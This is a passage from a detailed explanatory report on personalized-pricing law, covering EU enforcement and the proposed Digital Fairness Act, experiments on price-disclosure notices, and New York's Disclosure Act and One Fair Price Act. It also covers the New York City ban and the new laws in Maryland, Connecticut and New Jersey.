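| Maximum penalty | Set by each country, with a 4 percent minimum ceiling in coordinated cases | $1,000 per violation |
| Claims by shoppers | Possible for unfair practices | None under the Act |

### Enforcement in Europe

The best-documented case concerns the dating app Tinder. Chambers' *Information Technology 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that the Swedish Consumers' Association found in 2022 that Tinder charged users different prices without making the reasons clear. National consumer authorities then opened a joint investigation, which the Swedish and Dutch agencies led and the European Commission coordinated. In March 2024 Tinder committed to telling users when it had used automated means to personalize their discounts.

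As with Instacart, the authorities acted after an outside group had compared prices.

There is little evidence on how many sellers comply. *Überprüfung des EU-Verbraucherrechts in Bezug auf personalisierte Online-Werbung und Preisgestaltung* describes a search of websites that the German research institute WIK carried out for an EU review of consumer law. WIK found "patchy" compliance with the rules on personalized advertising and concluded that consumers could not make truly informed choices. That finding doesn't apply directly to prices, because shoppers can see an ad but usually can't tell a personalized price from any other.

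### The Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member country. Article 13 would go beyond notices and ban personalized pricing based on profiling when it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the shopper is a minor or vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

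Vulnerability would include disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune serious enough to impair a person's judgment. A funeral company that raised its online prices for a visitor because it knew she had just lost a parent would probably violate the ban. If its software charged her more without anyone knowing about the death, the ban might not apply, and under the proposal sellers needn't process additional personal data to find out who is vulnerable. According to the blog, this makes the ban narrower than it first appears. A student discount would usually remain lawful because it is unlikely to harm the student.

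The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for certain violations across the EU. The regulation would apply 12 months after it entered into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it.

The existing notice duty is in the Consumer Rights Directive, which the proposal would leave in place. A companion directive would amend that law to reduce sellers' administrative burdens while, according to the Commission, maintaining consumer protection. The Commission seems to have given less attention to dynamic pricing than to personalized pricing. Tar and Bertuzzi (2025), reporting for the news service MLex, found that two questionnaires the Commission sent out while preparing the proposal included questions on personalized pricing but none on dynamic pricing.

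Early reactions from outside the Commission were mixed. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) left open whether the proposal would protect shoppers well against price personalization. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomed several parts but argued that the proposal still leaves too much work to users. Experiments with price notices give some support to that complaint.

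### Noticing and understanding

The OECD commissioned the most direct test from researchers in Ireland. For *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*, Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues (2021) recruited a representative sample of 210 adults in Dublin in October 2019 and another 210 in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020. Everyone took part in person, on a laptop.

Participants first completed a task that revealed personal information related to what they might be willing to pay. They then shopped in a simulated online store, and some of the purchases were real. For each purchase, they could choose between two retailers that sold equivalent items in separate browser tabs. One retailer personalized some of its prices, making them higher or lower than the other's.

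The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group repeatedly saw a notice in the personalized tab stating that the retailer had used their personal data to calculate the prices. Another saw the same notice with an explanation that the prices might be higher or lower than other consumers'. The third saw no notice.

Few people remembered the notices when asked afterward. In Dublin, 6 to 38 percent did, depending on the version and how strictly the researchers defined remembering. In Santiago, 4 to 15 percent did. These figures may understate how many people saw the notices, since a person can read one and forget it within minutes. But the notices also had at most a negligible effect on whether people realized, while shopping, that prices were personalized.

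The weaker notice resembles New York's in content but is worded differently, and more people may notice New York's because it is in capital letters. On the other hand, the participants had nothing to do but shop, and shoppers who are distracted or in a hurry will probably pay less attention.

Shoppers who read New York's notice still have to work out whether to look for a better price, and the National Retail Federation predicts that many of them will wrongly assume they are paying extra. The stronger notice in the experiment addressed that risk by stating that prices could be higher or lower. So few people took in either version that the results can't establish how an attentive reader would interpret New York's wording.

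Esposito (2020) argues in *Making Personalised Prices Pro-Competitive and Pro-Consumers* for also showing shoppers the non-personalized price. A shopper who sees "your price $18, standard price $20" can tell that the personalized price is lower, which New York's notice doesn't reveal. This works for a store with a stable regular price, but a seller that personalizes almost every price would have to invent a standard one and could set it high enough to make every offer look like a bargain.

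### Trust in the seller

The participants in Dublin and Santiago ignored the notices but didn't approve of personalized pricing. When the researchers later showed them examples, they overwhelmingly rated it unfair, even when it led to a discount. Two-thirds of those in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed online. Consumers International's *New Research* reports that 97 percent of respondents to a separate international survey had at least some concern about personalized pricing.

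These answers show what shoppers think of the practice, but a shopper might dislike it and still trust her usual store. Retailers fear that the notice will make such shoppers distrust the store too. Chad Yoes, a former Walmart pricing executive, warned that New York's law could undermine trust between retailers and customers, TechSpot reported. He also said that most big retailers use data to offer discounts to groups of customers, not to raise individual prices across their main sites.

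The wording of a notice can weaken or strengthen shoppers' reactions. *Consumers Beware* (van Boom, van der Rest and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of how people would respond if the law required businesses to disclose that they based prices on customers' behavior. Some wordings changed people's stated intention to buy, and wording more in line with the shopper's own interest increased it. Sellers who can write their own notice, as in Europe, therefore have a reason to choose a sentence about "offers selected for you". New York prescribes the sentence, which leaves sellers less room to do this.

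The word "algorithm" in New York's required disclosure may even reassure people. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes a study in which more than 350 participants imagined shopping for insurance and read that the insurer varied its prices by characteristics such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some were told that a sales manager set the prices and others that an algorithm did, and those told about the algorithm judged the pricing fairer.

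That result doesn't mean that mentioning an algorithm makes shoppers trust a grocery store. The study compared an algorithm with a human manager, but a New York shopper will compare a price with the notice to one without it. People may also be less tolerant of personalized prices for milk than for insurance.

### Buying elsewhere

Participants in the OECD experiment could switch stores with one click, but the notices still had no effect on purchases. When the personalized retailer had raised its prices, participants paid on average 2 percent more than they would have for the equivalent item in the other tab. The notices didn't help them take advantage of personalized discounts either.

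The OECD's summary of the experiment, *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (2021), is a little more cautious and states that the results cannot confirm a significant effect on purchases. That reading is better because, with three groups in each city, only about 70 people per city read each notice, too few to rule out a modest effect. Shoppers also have little to gain by switching over a 2 percent gap, and people might react differently to a hotel room that costs $60 more.

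Shoppers who do read a pricing notice could respond by changing the information they give the seller instead of leaving. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, a 2023 experimental paper, reports that people changed the answers they gave a statistical model when they knew it would set their price. The paper concludes that teaching consumers how sellers use data and requiring sellers to offer transparency and control work best together, and that either one alone could leave consumers worse off. New York's notice doesn't identify the data used to set the price, so shoppers can't easily tell which information to change.

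Porat argues in *Bargaining with Algorithms* that shoppers can regain some market power by bargaining with pricing software. Porat's preregistered experiment offered participants a $10 gift card over several rounds, with an algorithm setting the price based on their earlier decisions. Participants who refused the card in one round might get a better price in the next. The experiment also tested a disclosure mandate as one way regulators could help. But bargaining takes time, so it is less practical for medicine than for purchases that are easier to delay, such as shoes.

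### When a notice would change sellers' prices

A notice could protect people who never read it if it drove away enough other customers to make sellers stop personalizing prices. Suppose a store can either charge everyone the same price without a notice, or personalize its prices and display a notice. If personalizing raises its average profit per customer by 5 percent, the store earns less than it would with a single price once the notice drives away more than about 4.8 percent of its customers. At that point, it makes 105 percent of the original profit per customer on 95.2 percent of the customers, which is almost exactly the original total.

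If personalization adds 19 percent, as in the ZipRecruiter trial, a seller could lose up to 16 percent of its customers.

The loss equals the share of customers who notice the sentence multiplied by the share of those customers who then leave. The table uses three recall rates from the OECD experiment: the highest in Dublin, and the highest and lowest in Santiago. It shows what share of the people who notice would have to leave before a single price became more profitable.

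| Customers who notice | If personalization adds 5% to profit | If it adds 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 13% | 42% |
| 15% | 32% | More than all of them |
| 4% | More than all of them | More than all of them |

At the lowest rate, the store would keep personalizing even if everyone who noticed left. The calculation assumes that the customers who leave are no more or less profitable than the rest and that nobody else hears about the notice. Publicity could change the result considerably. Instacart dropped its price tests within weeks of the shopping study, whose findings reached far more people than had taken part.

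Shoppers who want to avoid personalized prices also need a store that doesn't use them. If only one of two stores displays the notice, they can choose the other, which can advertise that it charges everyone the same. If both display it, switching doesn't help. The notice also stops being a useful warning if companies put it on ordinary delivery fees to be safe. Suppose a shopper sees it on 100 prices, of which 90 depend on delivery distance and 10 on her buying history. If she avoids all 100, she gives up 90 purchases over a practice she may not mind.

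A notice that only partly worked, leading small shops to drop the practice while large platforms continued, could create the kind of mixed market that Rhodes and Zhou found can be worst for consumers.

A shopper who sees an unusually high price can't tell whether stock is low or the seller has profiled her. Some sellers may try to ease that suspicion without giving up flexible prices. Aflaki and Zhang studied the use of stock information for this purpose in a 2025 article cited in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026).

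Another line of research suggests giving shoppers control over their data, not just a notice. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) modeled a market in which consumers decide what sellers learn about them. In a simple example, a single seller has no supply costs, and shoppers value its product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10. The seller's most profitable single price is $5, at which half the shoppers don't buy.

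If shoppers could reveal only their exact value or nothing, sharing would not help them, because the seller would charge them that value. If they can instead prove that the product is worth less than $5 to them without giving the amount, the seller's best price for that group is $2.50. Shoppers who value the product at between $2.50 and $5 can now buy it and are better off, while those with higher values still pay $5. The researchers found that when there are competing sellers, sharing data can also make them compete harder and lower prices even for people who share nothing.

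Neither New York's notice nor the European one gives shoppers this kind of control. A separate EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to some automated decisions, and the directive leaves that right intact. But refusing all profiling is the all-or-nothing choice that brings no benefit in the one-seller model. Shoppers need a way to share some facts and withhold others, and sellers have little reason to build one.

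### New York prices before and after the law

As of early December 2026, there is no known before-and-after study of New York prices or published experiment testing the Act's exact sentence. The notice's effect in New York can therefore so far only be inferred from evidence on other wordings and other markets.

A before-and-after study would need a comparison with another state. Suppose the gap between the highest and lowest price for the same basket fell from 6 percent to 3 percent in New York after November 10, 2025, and from 6 percent to 5 percent in New Jersey. If the two markets would have changed by the same amount without the law, the law accounts for 2 of the 3 percentage points. Instacart ended its item price tests everywhere that December, which would complicate the comparison because it would have made prices more uniform in both states.

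Researchers would also have to measure what people pay on average. If half of a store's customers pay $18 for a shirt and half pay $22, the store can end personalization by charging everyone $20 or $22. Either price removes the gap, but at $22 the notice has only raised the price for customers who used to pay $18. Sellers' records should contain the prices from before the law, which outsiders would now find hard to reconstruct.

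## New York State and New York City move to ban personalized prices

On June 4, 2026, less than seven months after the Disclosure Act took effect, the New York legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the earlier law's notice requirement with a ban on most personalized pricing. The bill needs Governor Hochul's signature, and she has until December 31 to act, according to *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The New York City Council passed a similar ban on November 12.

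### What the state bill prohibits

The bill rewrites § 349-a, the section that now requires the notice. The final text from the New York State Senate defines "surveillance pricing" as pricing that an algorithm sets "completely or in part", using personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. The bill would bar businesses from setting or advertising such prices. It would also bar them from collecting, keeping, selling or sharing personal data for that purpose, which the Disclosure Act allows.

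The bill would apply if two customers' prices differ because of their data, so a seller could no longer argue that its prices fall outside the law because they never fluctuate.

The bill also settles questions the law left open about rides and deliveries. Location data that a customer knowingly shares would not count as personal data when a company uses it to calculate the cost of a trip or delivery, or "to assess local supply and demand conditions". Ordinary surge fares and delivery fees based on distance would therefore be lawful. A company could not charge passengers more for having no competitor's app installed, because that information comes from their phones and is not location data.

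Random price tests would remain a hard case under the bill. A grocery site that assigns test prices by account number probably has to show the notice today. The bill would probably ban that test, though the site could still compare prices between stores or between days.

The ban would apply to purchases for household use in New York and to purchases from a company based in the state, so a Manhattan retailer could not personalize its prices for a shopper in Ohio.

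Insurers would remain exempt, but financial institutions would lose their general exemption. The bill instead exempts prices and terms based on creditworthiness, so a bank could still charge a riskier borrower more for a loan. It also exempts prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorizes. A company that supplies pricing software would not be liable for a client's violation unless it showed "reckless disregard" of what the client was doing.

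### The discounts it allows

Every discount in the bill starts from a "reference price". This is the full amount, including mandatory fees, at which the seller has openly offered the product to the public for a reasonably substantial and recent period. Sales that anyone can use, such as a clearance or a flash sale, stay lawful. If a seller uses personal data to decide who gets a discount, the discount must fall into one of these groups:

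- discounts for members of a loyalty program that they knowingly joined, on published terms and open to all members in a local market, with higher tiers for past purchases if the seller discloses them;
- discounts for broad groups such as veterans, seniors or teachers, and for birthdays, if the customer supplied the information and the seller did not infer it;
- discounts based only on the customer's past purchases from that seller, including when and how often they bought, returned or canceled something, if the seller discloses that it uses this history;
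- on an online marketplace, discounts based on past purchases from the particular merchant, or a one-time offer to people who are new to that merchant.

The seller must offer the discount to everyone who meets the conditions it has disclosed. It may not combine purchase history with other personal data, except membership in its loyalty program. It may apply a discount automatically if it tells the customer they qualify.

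The bill deletes the Disclosure Act's exemption for discounts to existing subscribers. To discourage cancellations, a streaming service could still offer a lower price to everyone who has paid for 12 months in a row, if it disclosed that rule. It probably could not base the discount on how little subscribers had watched lately, because viewing is not a purchase.

### Penalties and the end of the notice

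Only the attorney general could enforce the state ban. She would no longer have to send a warning letter and give the seller time to correct the violation. She could ask a court for an injunction on five days' notice. The court would have to order restitution and damages for shoppers "where appropriate" and impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one.

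Neither the bill nor the current law defines what counts as one violation. If a retailer showed unlawful prices to 10,000 shoppers and a court counted one violation per shopper, the maximum penalty would be almost $200 million under the bill, compared with $10 million under the Disclosure Act.

The ban would start on the 180th day after the bill becomes law, which would be June 29, 2027, if Hochul signs on December 31. Sellers must keep showing the notice until then, when the bill would remove the requirement. Sellers would have to tell shoppers who qualifies for a discount and whether it depends on past purchases, but they would no longer have to show a fixed warning that an algorithm had used shoppers' data. Repeal would probably also end the National Retail Federation's appeal, since there would be no notice left to challenge.

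### What lawmakers dropped

Senator Rachel May introduced the bill in December 2025 with a private right of action. Lawmakers weakened its enforcement twice, as the New York State Senate's original text and May 2026 version show.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 | Passed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Attorney general and injured individuals | Attorney general, local officials and probably individuals, through § 349 | Attorney general |
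| Maximum penalty | $10,000, then $25,000 for each later violation, plus a further penalty up to the profits | $5,000, then $20,000, or the profits if greater | $5,000, then $20,000 |
| Warning letter before a lawsuit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Algorithmic prices that use no personal data | Seller discloses the software and the factors it uses | Seller discloses prices that can change more than once in 24 hours | No rule |

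The last change has caused some confusion. Wilson Sonsini told clients that sellers would still have to disclose dynamic pricing, but the text that passed only defines dynamic pricing and imposes no duty on sellers that use it.

A separate bill from Senator Michael Gianaris would have banned personalized pricing and digital shelf labels in food stores and pharmacies (New York State Senate, *Senate Advances Legislation to Strengthen Consumer Protections, Prevent Unfair Pricing Practices*). These labels are small screens that let a store change a price without printing a new tag. The Senate passed the bill on May 13. The Assembly put it on its calendar on June 5 (FastDemocracy, *Protecting consumers and jobs from discriminatory pricing act*, 2025) but did not vote on it (Campbell, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*, 2026).

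A digital shelf label shows everyone in the aisle the same price, so on its own it makes dynamic pricing easier but not personalized pricing. The supermarket chain Kroger has confirmed that it uses digital tags to adjust prices quickly but denies using personal data to set them (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Under the One Fair Price Act, stores could keep using digital tags to change prices for all shoppers at once.

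### Hochul's decision

As of November 19, Hochul was still deciding, according to *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026). No decision is known as of early December.

The governor can sign the bill as it stands, veto it, or agree to sign it on condition that the legislature changes it, as New York governors often do. Lawmakers then pass the changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment, usually early in the next session. The governor can't rewrite a law alone, but the threat of a veto gives her considerable influence over the final text.

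Both sides are trying to use that influence. In its *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026), the lobbying firm O'Donnell Solutions expected talks on industry concerns, including an exemption for financial services. In *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), the American Economic Liberties Project asks Hochul to refuse such exemptions and restore the private right of action. On November 18 the Business Council of New York State began a campaign against the state and city measures, with a budget of at least $100,000.

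### The New York City ban

The city measure, Introduction 0891-2026, uses almost the same definition as the state bill. It would prohibit using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods or services when an algorithm sets those prices in whole or in part, according to the bill tracker intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). The ban would apply online and in stores. Speaker Julie Menin introduced the measure in May, and the Council approved it 44 to 5, with two members absent.

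The bill exempts some regulated activities and permits "bona fide discounts". According to The Chief's *Council bans companies from pricing based on personal data* (2026), lawmakers said these discounts include loyalty programs, buy-one-get-one-free offers, and discounts for veterans and students. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* criticizes two other provisions, which would let retailers use a shopper's location to assess local supply and demand, and use past purchases to give shoppers different discounts.

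The first of these, which is also in the state bill, could hurt people with few alternatives. Consumer Reports gives the example of a neighborhood with poor public transit and few grocery stores, where residents may keep ordering deliveries even at a higher price. A company could charge them more by describing their dependence as strong local demand.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would enforce the ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Small businesses could avoid the fine by promptly correcting the violation. In June the department asked the Council to let individuals sue as well, but the summary of the approved bill mentions enforcement only by the department.

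The department may be better placed than the attorney general to find violations. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run the FTC's consumer protection bureau and can issue subpoenas, and the department now has a bigger budget and a new data analysis division.

Mamdani has praised the bill but had neither signed nor vetoed it as of December 4, according to intro.nyc. Under the city charter, it becomes law if he does neither within 30 days, a period that ends around December 12. Public summaries of the bill give no start date for the ban. If Mamdani signs it, New York City would be the second American city to ban the practice, after Seattle. Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed state laws against it.

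The state bill doesn't mention city bans, so both bans could apply. A chapter amendment could change that, and Consumer Reports warns that city residents could be left with weaker protection if the state overrides the city's law.

### A surcharge and a coupon

Suppose a store sells shampoo to 100 customers. It normally charges $10, but its software uses personal data to select 40 customers and charges them $12. Another store normally charges $12, and its software sends a $2 coupon to 60 of its 100 customers. In both stores, 40 people pay $12 and 60 pay $10, so each store takes in $1,080.

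| | $10 item, $12 for some shoppers | $12 item, personal $2 coupon for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Act | Lawful with the notice | Lawful with the notice |
| State bill | Banned | Lawful if the coupon meets the bill's conditions |
| City bill | Banned | Lawful if the coupon is a "bona fide discount" |

The Disclosure Act treats the two stores almost the same way. The second store must show the notice beside the $10 price, but it might argue that the $12 price doesn't need the notice because everyone without a coupon gets that price.

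The state bill bans the surcharge no matter what data the store used, including the customer's own purchases. The store may send the coupon to, for example, everyone who has not bought shampoo there for three months, if it discloses that rule. If the software picks the 60 customers using their browsing history or estimated income, the coupon is also unlawful.

One reason to treat the two stores differently is that the second has to offer the shampoo openly at $12, so it may lose customers who have no coupon and see it for $11 elsewhere. Another is that its shoppers can learn the conditions and try to meet them, while the 40 customers at the first store don't know that the usual price is $10.

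But the first store could copy the second by raising its public price to $12, waiting until that price had been in use for a while, and sending coupons to most of its customers. The state bill limits this tactic by referring to federal guidance against fictitious reference prices, but it sets no minimum for how many customers must pay the reference price.

Consumer Reports makes a similar point about the city bill, using a diaper discount as an example. A retailer might withhold the discount from a customer who often orders baby products in the middle of the night and pays for fast delivery, on the theory that a desperate parent will pay full price. The retailer hasn't raised her price, but she pays more than other customers because of what it knows about her. Under the state bill, the retailer would at least have to disclose a rule that excludes her, and the potential embarrassment could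 deter it from using one.

### Which discounts would disappear

The Business Council of New York State says it agrees that companies should not use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price, but it objects that the state bill would also stop them from charging less. *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), from the council, lists discounts it considers at risk, including birthday offers and reminders about a coat left in an online shopping cart. Attorney General James's office, which helped write the bill, disputes the council's reading.

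The list dates from May, and much of it is out of date because lawmakers changed several of the clauses it quotes before they passed the bill.

| Discount on the list | Under the passed state bill |
|---|---|
| Grocery coupons matched to past purchases | Lawful if the store uses only its own purchase records and discloses this |
| Birthday offers | Lawful if the customer supplied the date |
| Automatic discounts for seniors | Lawful if the customer supplied their age and the store tells them they qualify |
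| "We miss you" offers to former customers | Lawful if based only on past purchases and cancellations |
| A delivery app's offer for a restaurant the customer has never tried | Lawful once, for new customers of that restaurant |
| A discount on a product left in an online cart | Banned, unless everyone can get it |
| Restaurant offers based on orders combined with the customer's neighborhood | Banned |

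The Business Council is right about the last two, because putting a coat in a cart is not a purchase and the bill has no exception for browsing. A store could still lower the coat's price for everyone.

Even purchase history would be harder to use than the table suggests, because a seller has to offer the discount to anyone who meets the disclosed conditions. "Ten percent off if you haven't ordered in 90 days" is easy to disclose and apply. A machine-learning model might instead give one customer 10 percent off and another 25 percent, based on hundreds of details about their purchases. "Customers our model selects" probably would not count as a condition, since nobody could tell from it whether they qualified. The bill therefore protects discounts with simple rules better than discounts tailored by software to each person.

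James's office has not published a clause-by-clause answer to the Business Council. Its spokeswoman, Alexis Richards, told Clark that staff had already met the council and its members to answer their questions. When the bill passed, the New York State Senate (2026) published a statement in which May said its drafters had taken care to preserve loyalty programs and other promotions with clearly disclosed criteria. The bill does preserve them, but that doesn't rebut the complaint about abandoned carts.

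Menin said the city's ban would not affect discounts, according to *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026). Uber disagreed. Its delivery service, Uber Eats, lets restaurants offer discounts based on customers' past searches and orders. Company spokesman Josh Gold said the ban would make it harder for small restaurants with limited marketing budgets to compete with national chains. Discounts based on past orders seem to be allowed, since Consumer Reports complained that the city bill permits the use of purchase history, but discounts based on searches are much less likely to be.

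### The case for a ban instead of a notice

Supporters of the bans object to personalized pricing itself, not only to sellers' secrecy about it. EPIC (2026) told the City Council in June that using people's personal information to set prices is unfair and should be illegal. Assemblymember Emerita Torres, who sponsored the state bill, said prices should depend on supply and demand and "not your personal data", according to the public broadcaster BTPM (2026). A notice doesn't resolve that objection, because a customer who reads that an algorithm used her data still has to pay the higher price or find another store.

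They also argue that shoppers have lost a bargaining advantage. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers used to be essentially anonymous when a seller set its price. A shopkeeper could not charge desperate customers more without knowing they were desperate. A notice leaves the seller with that knowledge, while the state bill forbids collecting data for this purpose. In its *Memorandum in Support of A9349B and S8623B* (2026), Consumer Reports is especially concerned about profiles that infer a shopper's family structure, health or income.

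The experiments with price notices strengthen the case for a ban, because a ban doesn't depend on shoppers' attention.

A ban depends on enforcement, and it could make violations harder to see. The Disclosure Act requires sellers that personalize prices to say so. Under the bill, sellers that obey the law would stop personalizing prices, and any that continued would show ordinary-looking prices with no notice. Investigators would then have to rely on price comparisons, subpoenas or insiders. Smalley reports that the City Council cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people with low phone batteries more for the same ride.

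The evidence that shoppers currently need this protection is limited, as Smalley also notes. May's case for acting early is reasonable, but it is partly a prediction. She warned that as AI models get better at estimating what shoppers are willing to pay, individual prices could replace the system in which everyone gets the same price.

### What a ban could cost

The ban would most directly cost people who get personal discounts now. The Business Council claims that grocery coupons matched to past purchases save shoppers $20 to $50 a week, or about $1,000 to $2,600 a year. Its flyer gives no basis for that figure, and the bill that passed would allow most such coupons. The discounts it forbids are probably worth much less, though nobody appears to have measured them.

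Economic research gives opponents a better argument. If consumer markets work like the ZipRecruiter trial, a ban would raise prices for most customers, but the minority who pay the most would save more in total than the majority would lose. A ban could also leave some people without a product they could have afforded at a personalized price. The permitted discounts for students, seniors and lapsed customers would reduce but not eliminate that loss.

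The Partnership for New York City, a business group, argued in testimony on an earlier version of the city bill that a ban would mean fewer relevant offers and less revenue for local companies. It also called the city measure unnecessary because the state had just passed its own. NetChoice, a trade association for online companies, objected to making sellers build a compliance system for a single city's definition. The two definitions now nearly match, which reduces this problem, but sellers would still have to check each discount against two laws and answer to two enforcement agencies.

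A ban also carries some constitutional risk after a court ruling on rent-setting software, which a later section covers.

Some of these effects may reach people outside New York. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Smalley that companies forced to change their pricing for the city might do so nationwide. A retailer that found it too expensive to run two pricing systems would withdraw both its surcharges and its abandoned-cart discounts everywhere.

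## How other states treat personalized prices

Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey enacted bans on some personalized pricing in 2026, and only Maryland's is in force so far. Maryland's ban covers food, New Jersey's covers groceries and household goods, and Connecticut's applies to retailers of all kinds. In July 2026, more than 50 bills on personalized pricing were pending in 26 states, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

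### Maryland

Maryland Governor Wes Moore signed the first state ban on April 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. Maryland's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) prohibits "dynamic pricing", but defines the term as setting a personalized price based on a consumer's personal data. A supermarket can therefore still raise the price of strawberries for everyone at 5 p.m. without breaking this law. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, warns that states use these terms inconsistently, which may complicate compliance for retailers operating in several states.

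The law applies to food retailers with an establishment of at least 15,000 square feet and to services that deliver food from stores they don't run. A delivery app may not personalize its prices even when the food comes from a corner shop small enough to personalize its own.

These sellers may not use personal data to set a higher price for a consumer or group of consumers. The ban covers only food that is exempt from Maryland's sales tax, broadly food bought at a grocery store to eat elsewhere. A supermarket could still use a shopper's data to charge her more for shampoo or a hot sandwich. The law doesn't count de-identified or publicly available information as personal data.

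A second prohibition covers everything these sellers offer, including shampoo. They may not use protected-class data, such as a customer's ethnicity or disability, in a way that denies that customer an advantage other people get.

The ban on higher prices has nine exceptions, which Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists in full. Three cover differences in cost, supply or local demand, and two cover pricing errors and system outages. The other four matter most to shoppers:

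- promotional offers, loyalty benefits, and temporary discounts or price changes meant to keep existing customers;
- a price offered through a loyalty, membership or rewards program that any consumer may join;
- a price offered in connection with a subscription;
- a price offered to a consumer who agrees to provide personal data in exchange for it.

Three of these four exceptions refer to "a price" without requiring it to be lower. Suppose a supermarket sells cereal for $5 but quotes $6 in its app to a loyalty member who buys it every week. Read literally, the law allows the $6 price because anyone may join the program. A court might reject that reading, since it would let any store with a loyalty program escape most of the ban. A sentence buried in an app's terms of use may not satisfy the consent exception, because the act takes its definition of consent from Maryland's data privacy law.

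Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Maryland’s Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* criticizes the law for "too many industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement. The wording of the exceptions supports the complaint about loopholes. The complaint about enforcement is also fair, because the attorney general's office must notify a seller of a violation and allow 45 days to correct it. A supermarket could overcharge selected shoppers for six months, stop on the 44th day after the notice arrives and pay no penalty. If it doesn't stop, the maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat of the same violation, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. Shoppers can't sue under the act.

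The attorney general's office told the legislature that it would need another lawyer and a technologist to enforce the law, at a cost of about $325,000 a year. The Department of Legislative Services assumed only minimal extra spending on training and technical expertise. It said the office could request more money if it received more complaints than its staff could handle.

One draft would also have required merchants not covered by the food ban to display a notice almost identical to New York's. That requirement isn't in the official summary of the final law, so lawmakers apparently dropped it.

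### Connecticut

Connecticut passed its pricing rules three times in one session. Governor Ned Lamont signed the first version on May 27, 2026, as part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026). In early June he signed two bills that revised it. The second version would have taken effect in February 2027. The rules now take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Enacts Omnibus Privacy Law*.

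According to ICSC's *Surveillance Pricing Legislation Gains Momentum as States Wrap Up 2026 Sessions* (2026), the ban applies to retail sellers, including food stores, and to third-party delivery services. It is not limited to groceries, so it also covers shoe stores. Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* reports that other sellers may personalize prices if they disclose it.

*2026 Legislative Session* (2026), a guide to the second version by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, describes the division as between brick-and-mortar stores and online sellers. Stores and delivery services may not raise a price using personal data gathered through methods such as biometric monitoring, cameras or device tracking. An online seller that does so must display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

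Connecticut's disclosure is more informative than New York's, which has the same wording for discounts and surcharges. A shopper who reads it knows that she is paying more because of her data and has a reason to look elsewhere. Connecticut's requirement is also close to the narrower rule, limited to price increases, that the National Retail Federation says New York could have chosen.

It is hard to tell when a price has gone up, because a seller could list a high price and give most shoppers a discount from it, as EPIC warned in the New York case. The second version excused sellers from the notice when the price equaled the "bona fide market price", which at least gives investigators something to compare it with. But if shampoo sells for $10 at one store and $12 at another, a seller could argue that either is the market price.

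Ordinary promotions, loyalty programs and digital coupons remain lawful in Connecticut, according to Food Trade News' *Connecticut Becomes Second State to Restrict Dynamic Pricing* (2026). Consumer Reports says in its *Statement on the signing of Connecticut’s surveillance pricing bill into law* that the law improves on Maryland's in several ways, but objects that sellers don't have to disclose publicly who qualifies for a discount. A store could therefore give a discount to customers its software predicts will leave, and loyal customers would have no way of learning about it.

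Only the attorney general can enforce Connecticut's ban. It is part of the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, which normally lets anyone who has lost money sue, join a class action and seek punitive damages, but the legislature ruled out private suits over personalized pricing. Wiggin and Dana found that the legislature did the same for seven other provisions that session, most of them about technology, raising the number of provisions that only the attorney general can enforce from four to twelve. His office will have to divide its attention among subjects as different as AI companions, automated hiring and grocery prices.

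### New Jersey

Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's law on July 23, 2026. According to *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting ‘Surveillance’ Pricing for Groceries* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, the ban takes effect on August 1, 2027, and lawmakers had substantially narrowed the original proposal.

New Jersey's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) covers "groceries and other foodstuffs", a category that includes paper products, household cleaners, health and beauty products, and pet supplies as well as food and drink. The category excludes restaurant meals and other food prepared for immediate consumption. The act sets no minimum store size and applies to anyone who sells these products, so an online shop that sells only dog food has to comply.

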